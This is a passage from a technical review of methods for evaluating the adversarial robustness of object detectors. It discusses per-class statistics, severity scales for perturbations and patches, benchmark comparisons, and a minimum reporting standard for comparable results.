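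Worst-class results on CIFAR-100 suffer from small per-class samples. Zhi and colleagues' method raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%, but with 100 test images per class, that is a difference of one image.

Shah and colleagues provide an error bound for their class scores, with K classes, n images per class and an allowed failure probability δ:

error ≤ √(π ln(2K/δ) / (4n))

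For 10 classes with 1,000 images each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.069. For 1,000 classes with 50 images each, as in the ImageNet test, it is about 0.41, on a scale with a maximum of about 1.25. The bound is cautious, so the actual errors are probably smaller. Even so, whether cats or dogs rank as the weakest class means little, because cats scored within 0.015 of dogs in all four models where dogs came last.

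Bootstrap intervals show how uncertain each category's drop is. The evaluator should also set a minimum number of objects per category before seeing the results. A category can look weakest by chance, so one can identify the weakest category on half the test images and measure its drop on the other half. Fresh images matter because, as Jin and colleagues note, the weakest class on the training set may not be the weakest on the test set.

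### False boxes from other categories

A category can look fragile even when an attack affects only objects of other categories, because false detections lower its AP. Suppose a detector correctly finds all ten cats with a confidence of 0.8, and an attack makes it label ten dogs as cats with a confidence of 0.9. The detector still finds every cat, but the ten false boxes rank above the correct ones. Precision is 10/20 once all the cats are found, so AP for cats falls from 1 to 0.5.

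To catch this, the evaluator can report recall at a fixed confidence threshold alongside AP. In the example, recall for cats stays at 1. The evaluator can also recompute AP after removing the false boxes that lie on annotated objects of other categories. The resulting increase in AP is the part of the loss that came from misclassifying those objects, and a confusion matrix shows which categories they belong to.

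### Attacks that favour some categories

A category can keep a high AP under a whole-image attack because the attack focused mainly on other categories. Chen and colleagues' class-balanced loss reduces this problem, but attacking each category separately is the clearest check. If AP for sofas stays at 40 under the whole-image attack but falls to 5 under an attack on sofas alone, the detector wasn't robust on sofas.

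Separate attacks can still be unequal if they all stop after the same number of steps. Xu and colleagues compared giving every image the same number of steps with giving more steps to images with a larger estimated distance, using similar average computation. Varying the steps raised PGD's success rate across images by 3.45 percentage points on BDD100K but lowered it by 0.41 points on EventPed, so it doesn't always help.

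Equal step limits can nevertheless leave the attack on a difficult category unfinished, so the evaluator should check convergence separately for each category.

### Selecting objects and counting images

Keeping only objects that the detector found before the attack excludes ordinary misses, but it removes more objects from some categories than from others. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars and 40 of 100 traffic lights on clean images, and under attack still finds 45 of those cars and 24 of those traffic lights. It has lost 50% of the cars but only 40% of the traffic lights, so traffic lights look more robust, even though the detector now misses 76 of the 100 traffic lights and only 55 of the 100 cars. The 40 traffic lights in the sample may also have been the largest and clearest ones, which are not typical of the category.

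The evaluator should state what share of each category passed the selection and also report AP on all objects. Matching objects from different categories by size and clean confidence makes the comparison fairer.

Teli and Oh's image-level score, which requires only one surviving detection per image, favours categories that appear in groups. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of hiding each object, at least one of five people is still detected in 67% of images, but a lone stop sign is still detected in only 20%. Their other score, the average number of detections per image, also starts higher for categories with more objects per image. People often appear in groups and stop signs usually don't, which could help explain why people ranked first and stop signs last as the perturbation grew.

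Xu and colleagues' criterion has the opposite bias, because it counts an attack as successful if the detector loses at least one person in the image. An attack with a 20% chance of hiding each person would succeed on 67% of images with five people and 20% of images with one. Measuring the share of individual objects that the detector loses removes both biases.

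## What can a severity scale be based on?

A severity scale is a small set of numbered attack strengths with a stated rule for what each number means. If two studies test at level 3, readers can compare their scores without converting one paper's budget into the other's. What the rule holds constant determines how useful the comparison is. A level could fix the size of the pixel change, its visibility, the damage to a standard detector, the attacker's effort or, for a patch, the share of the image it covers. A scale can't hold all of these constant, because attacks with equal pixel changes can differ widely in visibility and damage.

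### What the levels of a corruption benchmark mean

Research on non-adversarial image corruption already has a widely used severity scale. Michaelis and colleagues took their 15 types of corruption, each with five levels, from ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark for classifiers. Each level is a setting in a program, such as the amount of noise to add. Researchers are not allowed to train on these corruptions, but the benchmark includes four others for tuning a model before testing.

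This format works well because a corruption such as a snow filter doesn't depend on the detector, so everyone can test on the same damaged images. Researchers have to compute a white-box attack again for every detector, so a scale can standardise the rule for making the images but not the images themselves. Transfer attacks are closer to corruptions, since researchers can compute them once and share them.

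Some corruption levels have a physical meaning. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with simulated fog, has three levels with attenuation coefficients β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The share of an object's light that gets through d metres of fog is exp(−βd). For a car 100 metres away, that share is 61%, 37% and 14%.

Most corruption levels have no such unit. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how strong they are. They applied 59 degradations from three collections to COCO photographs and averaged the difference between each clean image and its degraded version, using three measures:

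- PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared change), in decibels. A lower value means a larger change.
- SSIM compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.
- LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between their internal features. It is 0 for identical images and rises as they look more different.

These are some of the LPIPS values:

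| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality version | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

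By this measure, the mildest Gaussian noise is about as strong as the most severe pixelation. Level 3 of one program's Gaussian blur roughly matches level 1 of another's. The levels aren't always in order of strength, since elastic distortion is weaker at level 3 than at level 1. Five degradations in the image-quality collection, including one called "colour shift", had the same PSNR as an unchanged image at all five levels.

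The measures can also disagree. At level 5, the two versions of Gaussian blur have similar PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 decibels) and LPIPS values, but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. This twelvefold gap suggests that the two sets of SSIM values were calculated differently.

A level number therefore indicates little more than a setting for one corruption in one program. Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and publish the measured strengths next to them. They also label each degradation by its source, such as the weather or the camera's sensor, and by its visible effect, such as noise or blur. The two labels are separate because defocus, camera motion and smoothing software all blur an image, but a detector that performs well on one may fail on another.

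Becker and colleagues call their measures "descriptive rather than predictive", and adversarial attacks illustrate the difference. The mildest Gaussian noise has a PSNR of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 19 levels out of 255, more than twice the usual attack budget of 8. Yet a Faster R-CNN keeps about half its COCO score on average across all 15 corruptions and five severity levels, while white-box attacks with a budget of 8 reduce ordinary detectors' scores to almost zero.

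The damage at a given level also depends on the images. With the same corruptions and the same metric, Faster R-CNN kept only 33% of its clean score on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

### Pixel budget

The most direct way to number attacks is by perturbation budget. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, did this for CADA, a collection of attacked driving scenes. CADA has four levels with L∞ budgets of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and level 0 is the clean image. The models under test were not object detectors but vision-language models, which answer questions about a scene in words. Higher scores are better:

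| Level | L∞ budget | Budget out of 255 | Dolphins | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.88 | 53.55 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 40.48 | 48.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 10.2 | 39.73 | 47.36 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 15.3 | 37.76 | 47.67 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 35.57 | 46.96 |

The evenly spaced budgets don't produce evenly spaced losses. Level 1 accounts for 82% of DriveLM's total loss and 47% of Dolphins'. DriveLM scores 0.31 points higher at level 3 than at level 2, but this rise may be noise, since its scores in the study's main experiments had a spread of about 0.6 to 0.7 points over three runs.

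CADA's severity levels would be too high for white-box tests of ordinary detectors. Its lowest budget is about 5/255, and the undefended detectors in earlier sections had lost nearly all their AP by 4/255, so all four levels would probably give scores near zero. Larger budgets make more sense for CADA itself, because Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations without access to the models under test, mainly using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The range of a pixel-budget scale therefore needs to suit the attacker's level of access to the model being tested.

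#### One symbol with several meanings

Two attacks with the same ε don't necessarily have the same budget. Winter and colleagues compared what the setting controls in four attacks with the change they measured in the finished images:

| Attack | What ε controls | Setting | Measured L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Largest change in the final image | 10 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Change at each step | 10 | 43.5 |
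| CAA | Change at each step | 30 | 56.1 |
| OSFD | Limit set during the attack | 5 | 7.0 |
| PhantomSponges | L2 norm | 70 | 90.0 |

EBAD's ε is a budget in the usual sense, but CAA's steps add up to more than its setting, and OSFD exceeds its nominal setting by 2 levels. PhantomSponges' setting of 70 doesn't match the measured L2 norm of its perturbation, which is 9,746, or about 38 with pixel values from 0 to 1.

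A severity scale can define its levels by the measured difference between the clean image and the final attacked image. If it used ε instead, EBAD and CAA would share a level at ε = 10, even though CAA's largest change is more than four times EBAD's. When levels are based on the measured difference, evaluators can ignore each attack's internal settings, or adjust them until the difference reaches the required size.

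#### The effect of resolution

The norm also affects what a budget means at different image sizes. If an attack changes every value of a colour image by the same amount c, the L2 norm of the change is:

‖δ‖₂ = c × √(3 × height × width)

Changing every pixel value by 8/255 in a 224 × 224 image, a common size for classifiers, gives an L2 norm of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. In a 640 × 640 image, a common size for detectors, the same change gives 0.0314 × √1,228,800, or about 34.8. The L2 norm is almost three times as large, even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

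The same L2 level thus means a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change that Görnhardt and colleagues used.

The same L∞ level can differ in strength across image sizes, even though its value doesn't depend on size. The larger image has eight times as many values to change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a perturbation's effect grows in proportion to that number if the average weight stays the same. Networks built for larger images may have smaller weights, so the difference is hard to predict. Researchers using a pixel-budget scale should report the image size for any norm, and whether the limit applies before or after the detector resizes the image.

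### Visibility

Many attacks are supposed to go unnoticed, so one could define levels by how visible they are. A pixel budget is a rough guide at best. Winter and colleagues measured LPIPS, with a network called AlexNet, for eight attack settings on PASCAL VOC images. The table gives each mean, with the standard deviation between images for LPIPS:

| Attack and setting | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
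| EBAD, 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| PhantomSponges, 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| CAA, 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| EBAD, 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

OSFD has the smallest L∞ norm, but when computed on YOLOv3, its LPIPS is nearly twice that of EBAD at a setting of 10. Winter and colleagues report OSFD's LPIPS as 0.19 in their discussion and 0.20 in their detailed results. They conclude that L∞ is a poor model of human perception and that L2 follows LPIPS more closely. Rank correlations with LPIPS, calculated from the table, support the second conclusion, at about 0.98 for L2 and 0.47 for L∞. However, the sample is small, with eight settings of four attacks, and five of those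 settings belong to two attacks.

Image resizing may also distort the comparison between OSFD and EBAD. PASCAL VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on each side, which gives up to 750,000 colour values. If no value changed by more than 7 levels, the L2 norm could not exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060, but OSFD's average is 8,256. The likely reason is that OSFD resizes each image, and Winter and colleagues measured L∞ at the attack's size but L2 and LPIPS after resizing the image back. Resizing must have altered the pictures, so part of OSFD's high LPIPS may come from lost detail and not from the perturbation. Measuring the LPIPS of clean images resized in the same way would show how much.

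Winter and colleagues suggest, from their own impression of the images, that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly perceptible, while those above 0.3 have visible artefacts. They state that a proper threshold would need an in-depth study. These two values could separate three severity levels, but images from a single attack setting often fall into more than one. For example, CAA at a setting of 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If the values followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of the images would be below 0.2 and about half above 0.3.

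A visibility level therefore works better when it is set for each image than for a whole test set. For example, an evaluator could strengthen the attack on each image until LPIPS reached 0.2. Smooth skies and busy foliage would then get different pixel budgets, which is reasonable if the aim is equal visibility. But LPIPS is also computed by a neural network, and an attacker who optimises against it may find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS scores indicate. Levels based on LPIPS alone would need occasional checks by human viewers.

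#### Asking people

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran such a check on attacks against image classifiers. They showed 330 people recruited online 50 bird images each, at 224 × 224 pixels. The images were ten photographs in five versions: clean, and attacked with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. Participants had to decide whether each image had been perturbed.

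They usually missed the smallest perturbations, but they spotted most of those at a budget of 4 and over 80% at a budget of 8. Redgrave and Czajka therefore question whether a budget of 8 is small enough for an attack to count as truly successful.

The task was easier than noticing perturbations in everyday life because participants knew that some pictures were altered, had seen examples with budgets of 1 and 8, and judged several versions of the same photograph. Someone glancing at a security camera's feed would probably notice less. Four in five pictures were perturbed, and a person who always answered "perturbed" would have scored 100% at every budget. The low success rate at small budgets shows that most participants didn't do this, but interpreting the 80% success rate still requires knowing how often they wrongly flagged clean pictures.

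In the same study, people almost always missed an attack with a budget of 1, yet it cut an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on bird pictures from 73.7% when clean to 0.15%. Ordinary detectors also fail at small budgets under white-box attack, so a scale based on visibility would put most of their degradation curve into its lowest level. Such a scale would separate adversarially trained detectors better, because they still have some AP left at budgets of 4 and 8.

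### Damage to a reference detector

A third option is to choose a reference detector and define each level by how much the attack reduces its mAP. Level 1 might be the attack budget that reduces the detector's clean mAP by 20%, with levels 2 to 4 at 40%, 60% and 80%. None of the benchmarks discussed here numbers its levels this way. Becker and colleagues come closest. They report the relative drop of a YOLOv10 detector at every level of their degradations, but they treat the drop as a result and keep the original numbering.

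Severity levels based on the damage to a reference detector are useful for comparing different kinds of attack. A patch, a faint perturbation and simulated fog have no common unit of size, but if each removes 40% of the reference detector's mAP, an evaluator can test which does the most damage to other detectors.

The budgets behind the levels depend heavily on the reference, however. The invented detectors A and B from the section on degradation curves would give these budgets, with straight lines between the tested points:

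| Level | Drop in the reference's mAP | Budget if A is the reference | Budget if B is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.3 | 6.2 |

Level 2 with B as the reference is a stronger attack than level 3 with A. The reference itself loses 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% by definition, so its score on the scale gives no information about its robustness.

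A better attack would also change the levels. If researchers found one that did the same damage to A at half the budget, every budget in A's column would halve, and older level-3 results would no longer be comparable with new ones. Keeping the original attack would preserve the budgets, but the levels would describe the damage from an outdated method.

A damage level can also be misleading for newer detectors. At a setting of 10, CAA would be at the top of a scale based on Faster R-CNN, one of its source models, but it barely affected DINO. A reference level therefore has little meaning unless the attacker has the same access to every detector.

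Measurement errors can also distort a damage-based scale. Becker and colleagues point out that elastic distortion moves objects within the image while the marked boxes stay in place. Some correct detections then count as wrong, so the scale would overstate the distortion's strength. Taking the median drop across several fixed detectors with published parameters would make the levels depend less on one model's peculiarities, though the levels could still become dated.

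### Attacker effort

Levels could instead be based on how much work an attacker does, measured in optimisation steps, queries to the model or computing time. Dong and colleagues already plot classifier accuracy against steps and queries, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* plots detectors' mAP against steps. A simple extension would be to define levels 1 to 4 as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

Queries make the most sense as a unit of severity when the attacker can only send images to a system and read its output. The system's owner can limit or monitor the number of requests, so a level corresponds to something the defender controls. Wang and colleagues consider queries impractical for attacks on moving cars because of real-time requirements and limited access. Every attack in that setting would use zero queries, so the scale could not separate them.

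Steps are harder to compare because a step can involve very different amounts of work and information in white-box and query-only attacks. A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one forward and one backward pass. An attacker limited to queries could estimate the whole gradient by nudging each colour value up and down, but this would take about 2.5 million queries for an image of 640 × 640 pixels. Practical query attacks estimate only a small part of the gradient at a time.

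Computing time gives all attacks a common unit, but it depends on the hardware and on how efficient the code is. Slower attacks also don't necessarily do more damage. CAA took about five times as long per image as EBAD, but at a setting of 30 they cut DETR's mAP by almost the same amount, 54.7% and 53.9%. A universal perturbation such as PhantomSponges is hard to place on a scale of computing time, because the attacker computes it once and can then add it to any number of images with almost no further computation.

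Extra effort can also stop strengthening an attack. When Wang and colleagues varied the budget and the number of steps separately, larger budgets lowered the attacked model's score. Going from 20 to 200 steps generally strengthened the attack, but the pattern was not strictly consistent. Effort levels are useful for describing how long a defence withstands a particular attack, but as a measure of how much change a detector tolerates, they mix its robustness with the attacker's skill.

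### Size, for visible patches

Pixel budgets are of little use for patches, because a patch's L∞ norm may be close to 255 whether it covers a corner of the image or half of it. Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark for this reason, and because a patch's severity depends on properties such as size, shape and realism.

CADA includes a second set of images with patches on traffic signs, and its levels are based on size. Wang and colleagues collected 140 sign images of 224 × 224 pixels and added a patch at a random position. They tested only Dolphins on this set:

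| Level | Patch side, share of image side | Share of image area | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No patch | 0% | 56.56 |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 54.17 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.25% | 50.80 |
| 3 | 20% | 4% | 47.81 |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% | 46.54 |

Equal steps in side length produce unequal steps in area, and the largest patch covers more than six times the area of the smallest. Reports of patch size therefore need to state whether they mean side length or area. For their tests with small robot vehicles, Wang and colleagues started from patches of "12% of the original image size". Such a patch covers 1.4% of the image if the figure refers to side length, but more than eight times as much if it refers to area. With printed patches in place, the vehicles completed 2 of 18 runs without a collision, compared with 13 of 18 before, but that attack's strength is hard to place on CADA's own scale.

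A patch's share of the image can also differ from the share of the object it hides. Some of CADA's images show only a sign and others show a sign on a road, but a level-4 patch always covers 6.25% of the image. If the sign fills the frame, the patch hides about 6.25% of it. If the sign is half as wide and half as high as the image, the same patch could hide 25% of it, or miss it completely, because the patch's position is random. For attacks that place the patch on an object, the share of the object's area is a better basis. For background patches, such as those of Saha and colleagues, the natural choice is the share of the image together with the distance to the nearest object.

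A scale based on patch size doesn't guarantee useful levels either. Liu and colleagues' patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels per side all reduced mAP to almost zero, so a scale with these sizes would have given nearly the same result at all three levels.

#### Printed patches and viewing conditions

The size of a printed patch in a photograph changes with the camera's position. If a patch fills 40 × 40 pixels at 10 metres, it fills about 20 × 20 at 20 metres, a quarter as many pixels. It still covers the same share of the object, but the detector receives much less detail from the pattern. Turning a flat patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width.

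*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving simulator to control such conditions. For each attack, it renders three objects in ten kinds of weather, at five distances, from eight horizontal and two vertical angles, and in three locations. This gives 7,200 images per attack, with the same viewpoints for every attack. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, and its main score is recall.

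Results changed easily with the weather, distance and viewing angle. Lian and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier comparisons under loosely matched conditions were unreliable. They also found that the attacks performed differently in the simulator than their developers had reported, and they attribute the difference to newer detectors and stricter conditions.

The attacks on vehicles lowered average recall by up to 50%, while those on people lowered it by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because many vehicle attacks are designed for three-dimensional surfaces, while attacks on people typically use flat patches. The benchmark imports each attack's finished pattern, so it compares complete attacks and doesn't show how strong they would be at equal size. The benchmark standardises viewing conditions, and CADA standardises patch size. A severity scale for printed patches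 needs both, because a large patch seen from far away can be weaker than a small one nearby.

### Matching the basis to the purpose

The pixel budget is the best basis for comparing how much change detectors tolerate. Anyone can check it from the clean and attacked images, and its definition doesn't change when new detectors or attacks appear. The budget should double at each step of the scale, because ordinary detectors fail within a narrow range at the low end. For white-box attacks, L∞ budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 intensity levels at a stated image size would cover the range where ordinary detectors fail and the usual test budget for adversarially trained ones. Transfer attacks would need larger budgets.

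Visibility is the right basis if the question is whether a human operator would notice an attack. A scale based on visibility needs a limit for each image and evidence from people viewing pictures of the relevant kind and size. Redgrave and Czajka's results on small bird photographs don't automatically apply to a detector's street scenes.

The damage an attack does to reference detectors is more useful for planning a test than for defining its severity levels. A quick run on a few standard models shows which attack budgets leave scores well above zero, and researchers can use the results to match the strength of different types of attack within a single study. Query counts suit systems where an attacker can see only the outputs. For patch attacks, each level should specify how much of the object or image the patch covers, over a stated range of distances and angles.

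An evaluator can also define the levels by one basis and measure the others, as Becker and colleagues do for corruptions. For a level defined as an L∞ budget of 4, they could report the average LPIPS, how much it varies between images, and the relative drop in performance of two or three reference detectors. Readers could then see whether two attacks at the same level differ in visibility, without a formula that combines the measures into one number.

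A scale also needs to be extendable to higher severities. Becker and colleagues note that modern detectors may stay fairly stable over the usual five levels of a corruption and fail sharply beyond them. They add levels in equal steps of measured distortion, but the programs that produce the corruptions often can't go past level 5, so the extra levels all give the same image. A doubling scale of pixel budgets can continue to 16 and 32 if detectors become robust to the smaller budgets. Its upper limit is around 128, where an attacker can turn any image grey.

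## What must studies share for their results to be comparable?

Two studies can place their attacks at the same point on a severity scale and still produce scores that aren't comparable, because a score also depends on the images, the detector's parameters, the IoU threshold and how hard the attacker searched.

### Pairs of results that don't match

Nguyen and colleagues re-ran several published attacks on COCO images. In three cases their mAP before and after the attack differs sharply from another study's:

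| Attack and detector | Other study | Nguyen and colleagues | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD on YOLOv3, budget 10 | Winter and colleagues: 75.8 to 22.0 | 52.8 to 42.4 | Images, attack settings |
| TOG on YOLOv3 | Chow and colleagues, budget 8: 83.4 to below 3 | Budget 10: 52.8 to 21.7 | Images, parameters, attack code |
| DPatch on Faster R-CNN | Liu and colleagues, strongest patches: 75.1 to below 1 | 58.1 to 54.4 | Images, parameters, iterations |

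mAP fell by 71% in one EBAD study and by 20% in the other, although both took YOLOv3 from the MMDetection library and combined the same two source models. Winter and colleagues used PASCAL VOC images and the attack's default settings, while Nguyen and colleagues used COCO images and allowed 10 queries.

The images probably explain part of the gap. Both studies used a YOLOv3 trained on COCO, so only the PASCAL VOC images came from a dataset the model wasn't trained on. Retraining on clean PASCAL VOC images made the same attack much less damaging, which fits this explanation. However, the attack could also have weakened because its perturbations were made for the model before retraining.

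The DPatch gap is simpler to explain because Nguyen and colleagues stopped after 10 iterations. They say in one passage that the original attack needs 1,000 to 20,000 iterations, and in another that it needs up to 200,000. They rewrote the TOG attack in a different programming framework and warn that their results may differ from the original ones.

Even clean scores for the same detector vary widely between studies. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone has a clean mAP of 30.2 in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, 36.3 in Michaelis et al., 58.1 in Nguyen et al. and 79.3 in Winter et al. A score of 25 under attack would be a 17% drop from the lowest of these and a 68% drop from the highest.

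### Where practice varies

Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks on detectors, 12 of them with public code. They ran only five, including two in rewritten versions. They left out others because the code was outdated or its developers hadn't described the software it needed.

Definitions of success vary too. Five of the 12 recent attacks that Winter and colleagues compare in detail had results only as a success rate. EBAD counts as successful on an image if the detector gives the chosen object the attacker's label, with an IoU above 0.3. DPAttack, a patch attack, counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears. An attack that makes the detector label one of three dogs as a cat, as intended, would meet EBAD's criterion but not DPAttack's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore left success rates out of their comparison.

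The two audits differ on what EBAD's attacker knows. Nguyen and colleagues class it as a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can't see inside the model. Winter and colleagues call it grey-box because it needs the target model's loss, which an ordinary user of a detector wouldn't see.

Metrics can also differ within a single study. In one transfer test by Nguyen and colleagues, DETR's mAP fell by 16.6% overall, but by 28.0% for small objects, 17.6% for medium ones and 17.5% for large ones. The overall drop is smaller than all three because the overall mAP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the mAP for each size is averaged over ten thresholds. The choice of images also matters. EBAD, computed on Faster R-CNN alone, lowered that detector's mAP by 22.4% on all 5,000 COCO validation images and by 17.4% on a random 500, with settings that otherwise appear to be the same.

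*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in studies of patch defences: they differ in parameters, attacks and patch placement, and some score a defence by how well it locates the patch. In the paper's own comparison, the defence NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

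### Existing formats for reporting

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* writes the attack's strength into the name of the score:

ℓ∞-ReM with superscript 8 and subscript 20

This name stands for the reliability measure at an L∞ budget of 8 levels after 20 steps, so a reader can see when two scores come from different budgets. But the name omits the step size, so AARD's original test and its re-test would share the same label, even though only the smaller steps broke the defence.

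Armory, a software testbed for attacks and defences, separates the kinds of error instead. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* cover patch attacks on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. These are the results for an undefended detector on 20 street-level test images:

| | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Objects detected correctly | 82% | 65% | 57% |
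| Objects that disappeared | 16% | 32% | 40% |
| Objects with the wrong category | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Hallucinated boxes per image | 4.1 | 4.8 | 42.6 |

The three percentages in each column add up to 100, apart from rounding, so each marked object counts once. The second attack left only 8 percentage points fewer correct detections than the first but almost halved mAP, most likely because it added roughly 40 false boxes to each image.

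Armory also lists software versions and the number of attack iterations, but not the patch size, which is the main measure of a patch's strength. The test sets contain only 15 to 31 images. For detectors that also use depth, the permitted change in depth is 3 metres in every row except one, where it is 0.03. Readers can't tell whether 0.03 is a typo or a budget a hundred times smaller.

The HEART library's documentation advises measuring performance against attack effort. It also gives separate names to two easily confused scores. "Robust performance" covers all samples, while "adversarial performance" covers only those the model got right before the attack. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects on clean images and 40 of those 80 under attack, its robust performance is 40% and its adversarial performance is 50%. Without separate names, readers could easily mistake the two scores for results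 from different detectors. The same page wrongly describes mAP as the difference between the true and predicted boxes.

### A minimum record

A study that published the following would let others check a comparison before making it:

| Item | What to publish | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | File of parameters, software versions, input size | Treating two models with one name as the same model |
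| Images | List of file names | Confusing the attack's effect with easier or harder images |
| Objective and access | Attacked loss, source model, number of queries | Taking a failed transfer for robustness |
| Norm | Type, unit, and whether it applies before or after resizing | Equating budgets that share only a number |
| Search | Steps, step size, restarts | Taking a short or clumsy search for robustness |
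| Perturbation | Allowed budget and achieved size, with the spread between images | Crediting the detector when the attack used only part of its budget |
| Scores | AP for each category at every level, including zero, with IoU thresholds | Hiding weak categories, or reporting drops from an unknown baseline |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, number of images, repeated runs | Ranking detectors by chance differences |

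Results for the EBAD attack show why studies should report the perturbation an attack actually makes. EBAD did slightly more damage to YOLOv3 with one query than with ten (25.8% against 22.0%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the later steps reduced the pixel change from the permitted 10 levels to about 5. Their PSNR values don't show this, because PSNR rises as a perturbation shrinks, and it fell from 32.1 decibels after one query to 31.8 after ten. Measuring the L∞ and root-mean-square change for each image would show whether the perturbation shrank.

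The best way to share scores is to publish the detector's raw output. With up to 100 boxes per image and six numbers per box, the output for 5,000 COCO images takes about 12 megabytes per attack level. Anyone could then recompute AP at another IoU threshold, for one category or for a resampled set of images. Raw output also makes mistakes easier to fix. In Winter and colleagues' breakdown of localisation and classification errors, the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical to the last digit. The two detectors have different mAP values, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other.

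Sharing the attacked images also helps if the file format preserves the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues saved their 94,000 images as PNG files, which, unlike JPEG files, don't lose detail.

### Costs and risks of a standard

Researchers already have most of the information for the record, so reporting it takes little effort. Testing several attack strengths and repeating the search take much more computing time. On the graphics card that Nguyen and colleagues used, ten steps of TOG on Faster R-CNN took 3.9 seconds per image, so testing five strengths on 5,000 COCO images would take about 27 hours. EBAD, at 20 seconds per image, would need almost six days.

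A small laboratory could run the full curve on a published random subset and test a single attack strength on the whole set. The EBAD result on 500 images shows that such a curve needs uncertainty intervals. For classifiers, Scionis and colleagues suggest another option, choosing the best combination of attacks for a stated amount of computation. An evaluation with less computation gives a looser upper bound on robustness, but readers know how much was used.

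A bigger risk is that developers build defences to beat a fixed set of attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses only general-purpose attacks, because they work on every architecture and the benchmark aims to compare models, not to measure absolute robustness. That reasoning fails if one model has a defence that happens to stop those attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence could largely bypass existing patch defences. Training on their collection of patches improved existing defences by an average of 15 points of AP50, but a high score on familiar patches is weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

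Reporting the worst result as well as the average helps a little. Across the detectors and patches that Zheng and colleagues tested, three defences were almost tied on average AP50 for people, at 75.9 to 76.5, but their lowest scores were 55.8 for NutNet, 46.9 for NAPGuard and 41.0 for PAD. An attacker can still push the score below the lowest in a fixed suite, so I think a standard should specify what studies must record and require a minimum set of attacks, plus at least one more adapted to the defence.

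Standard software can also go out of date. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools and classed only five as active in January 2026. Of the rest, 22 had received no code changes for 180 days, and the owner of the other had archived it. An inactive tool may still work, but perhaps not with newer detectors. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of a tool and of the software it depends on.

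The last objection is that different applications need different measures. *ARMOR* (2026) evaluates a defence for car detection in aerial images, using the detector's average confidence in the real objects as the main score and AP as a secondary one. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls for benchmarks for self-driving cars to use road events and safety measures, alongside the perturbation budget and the number of queries.

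Some models have no average precision (AP) because they don't give their boxes confidence scores to rank them by. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared detectors with vision-language models of this kind, which write out a box as text. They put a patch on a person in each image and counted how often the model failed to find the person. Because any patch hides part of the body, they counted only images in which the model still found the person with a plain grey square of the same size in place of the patch.

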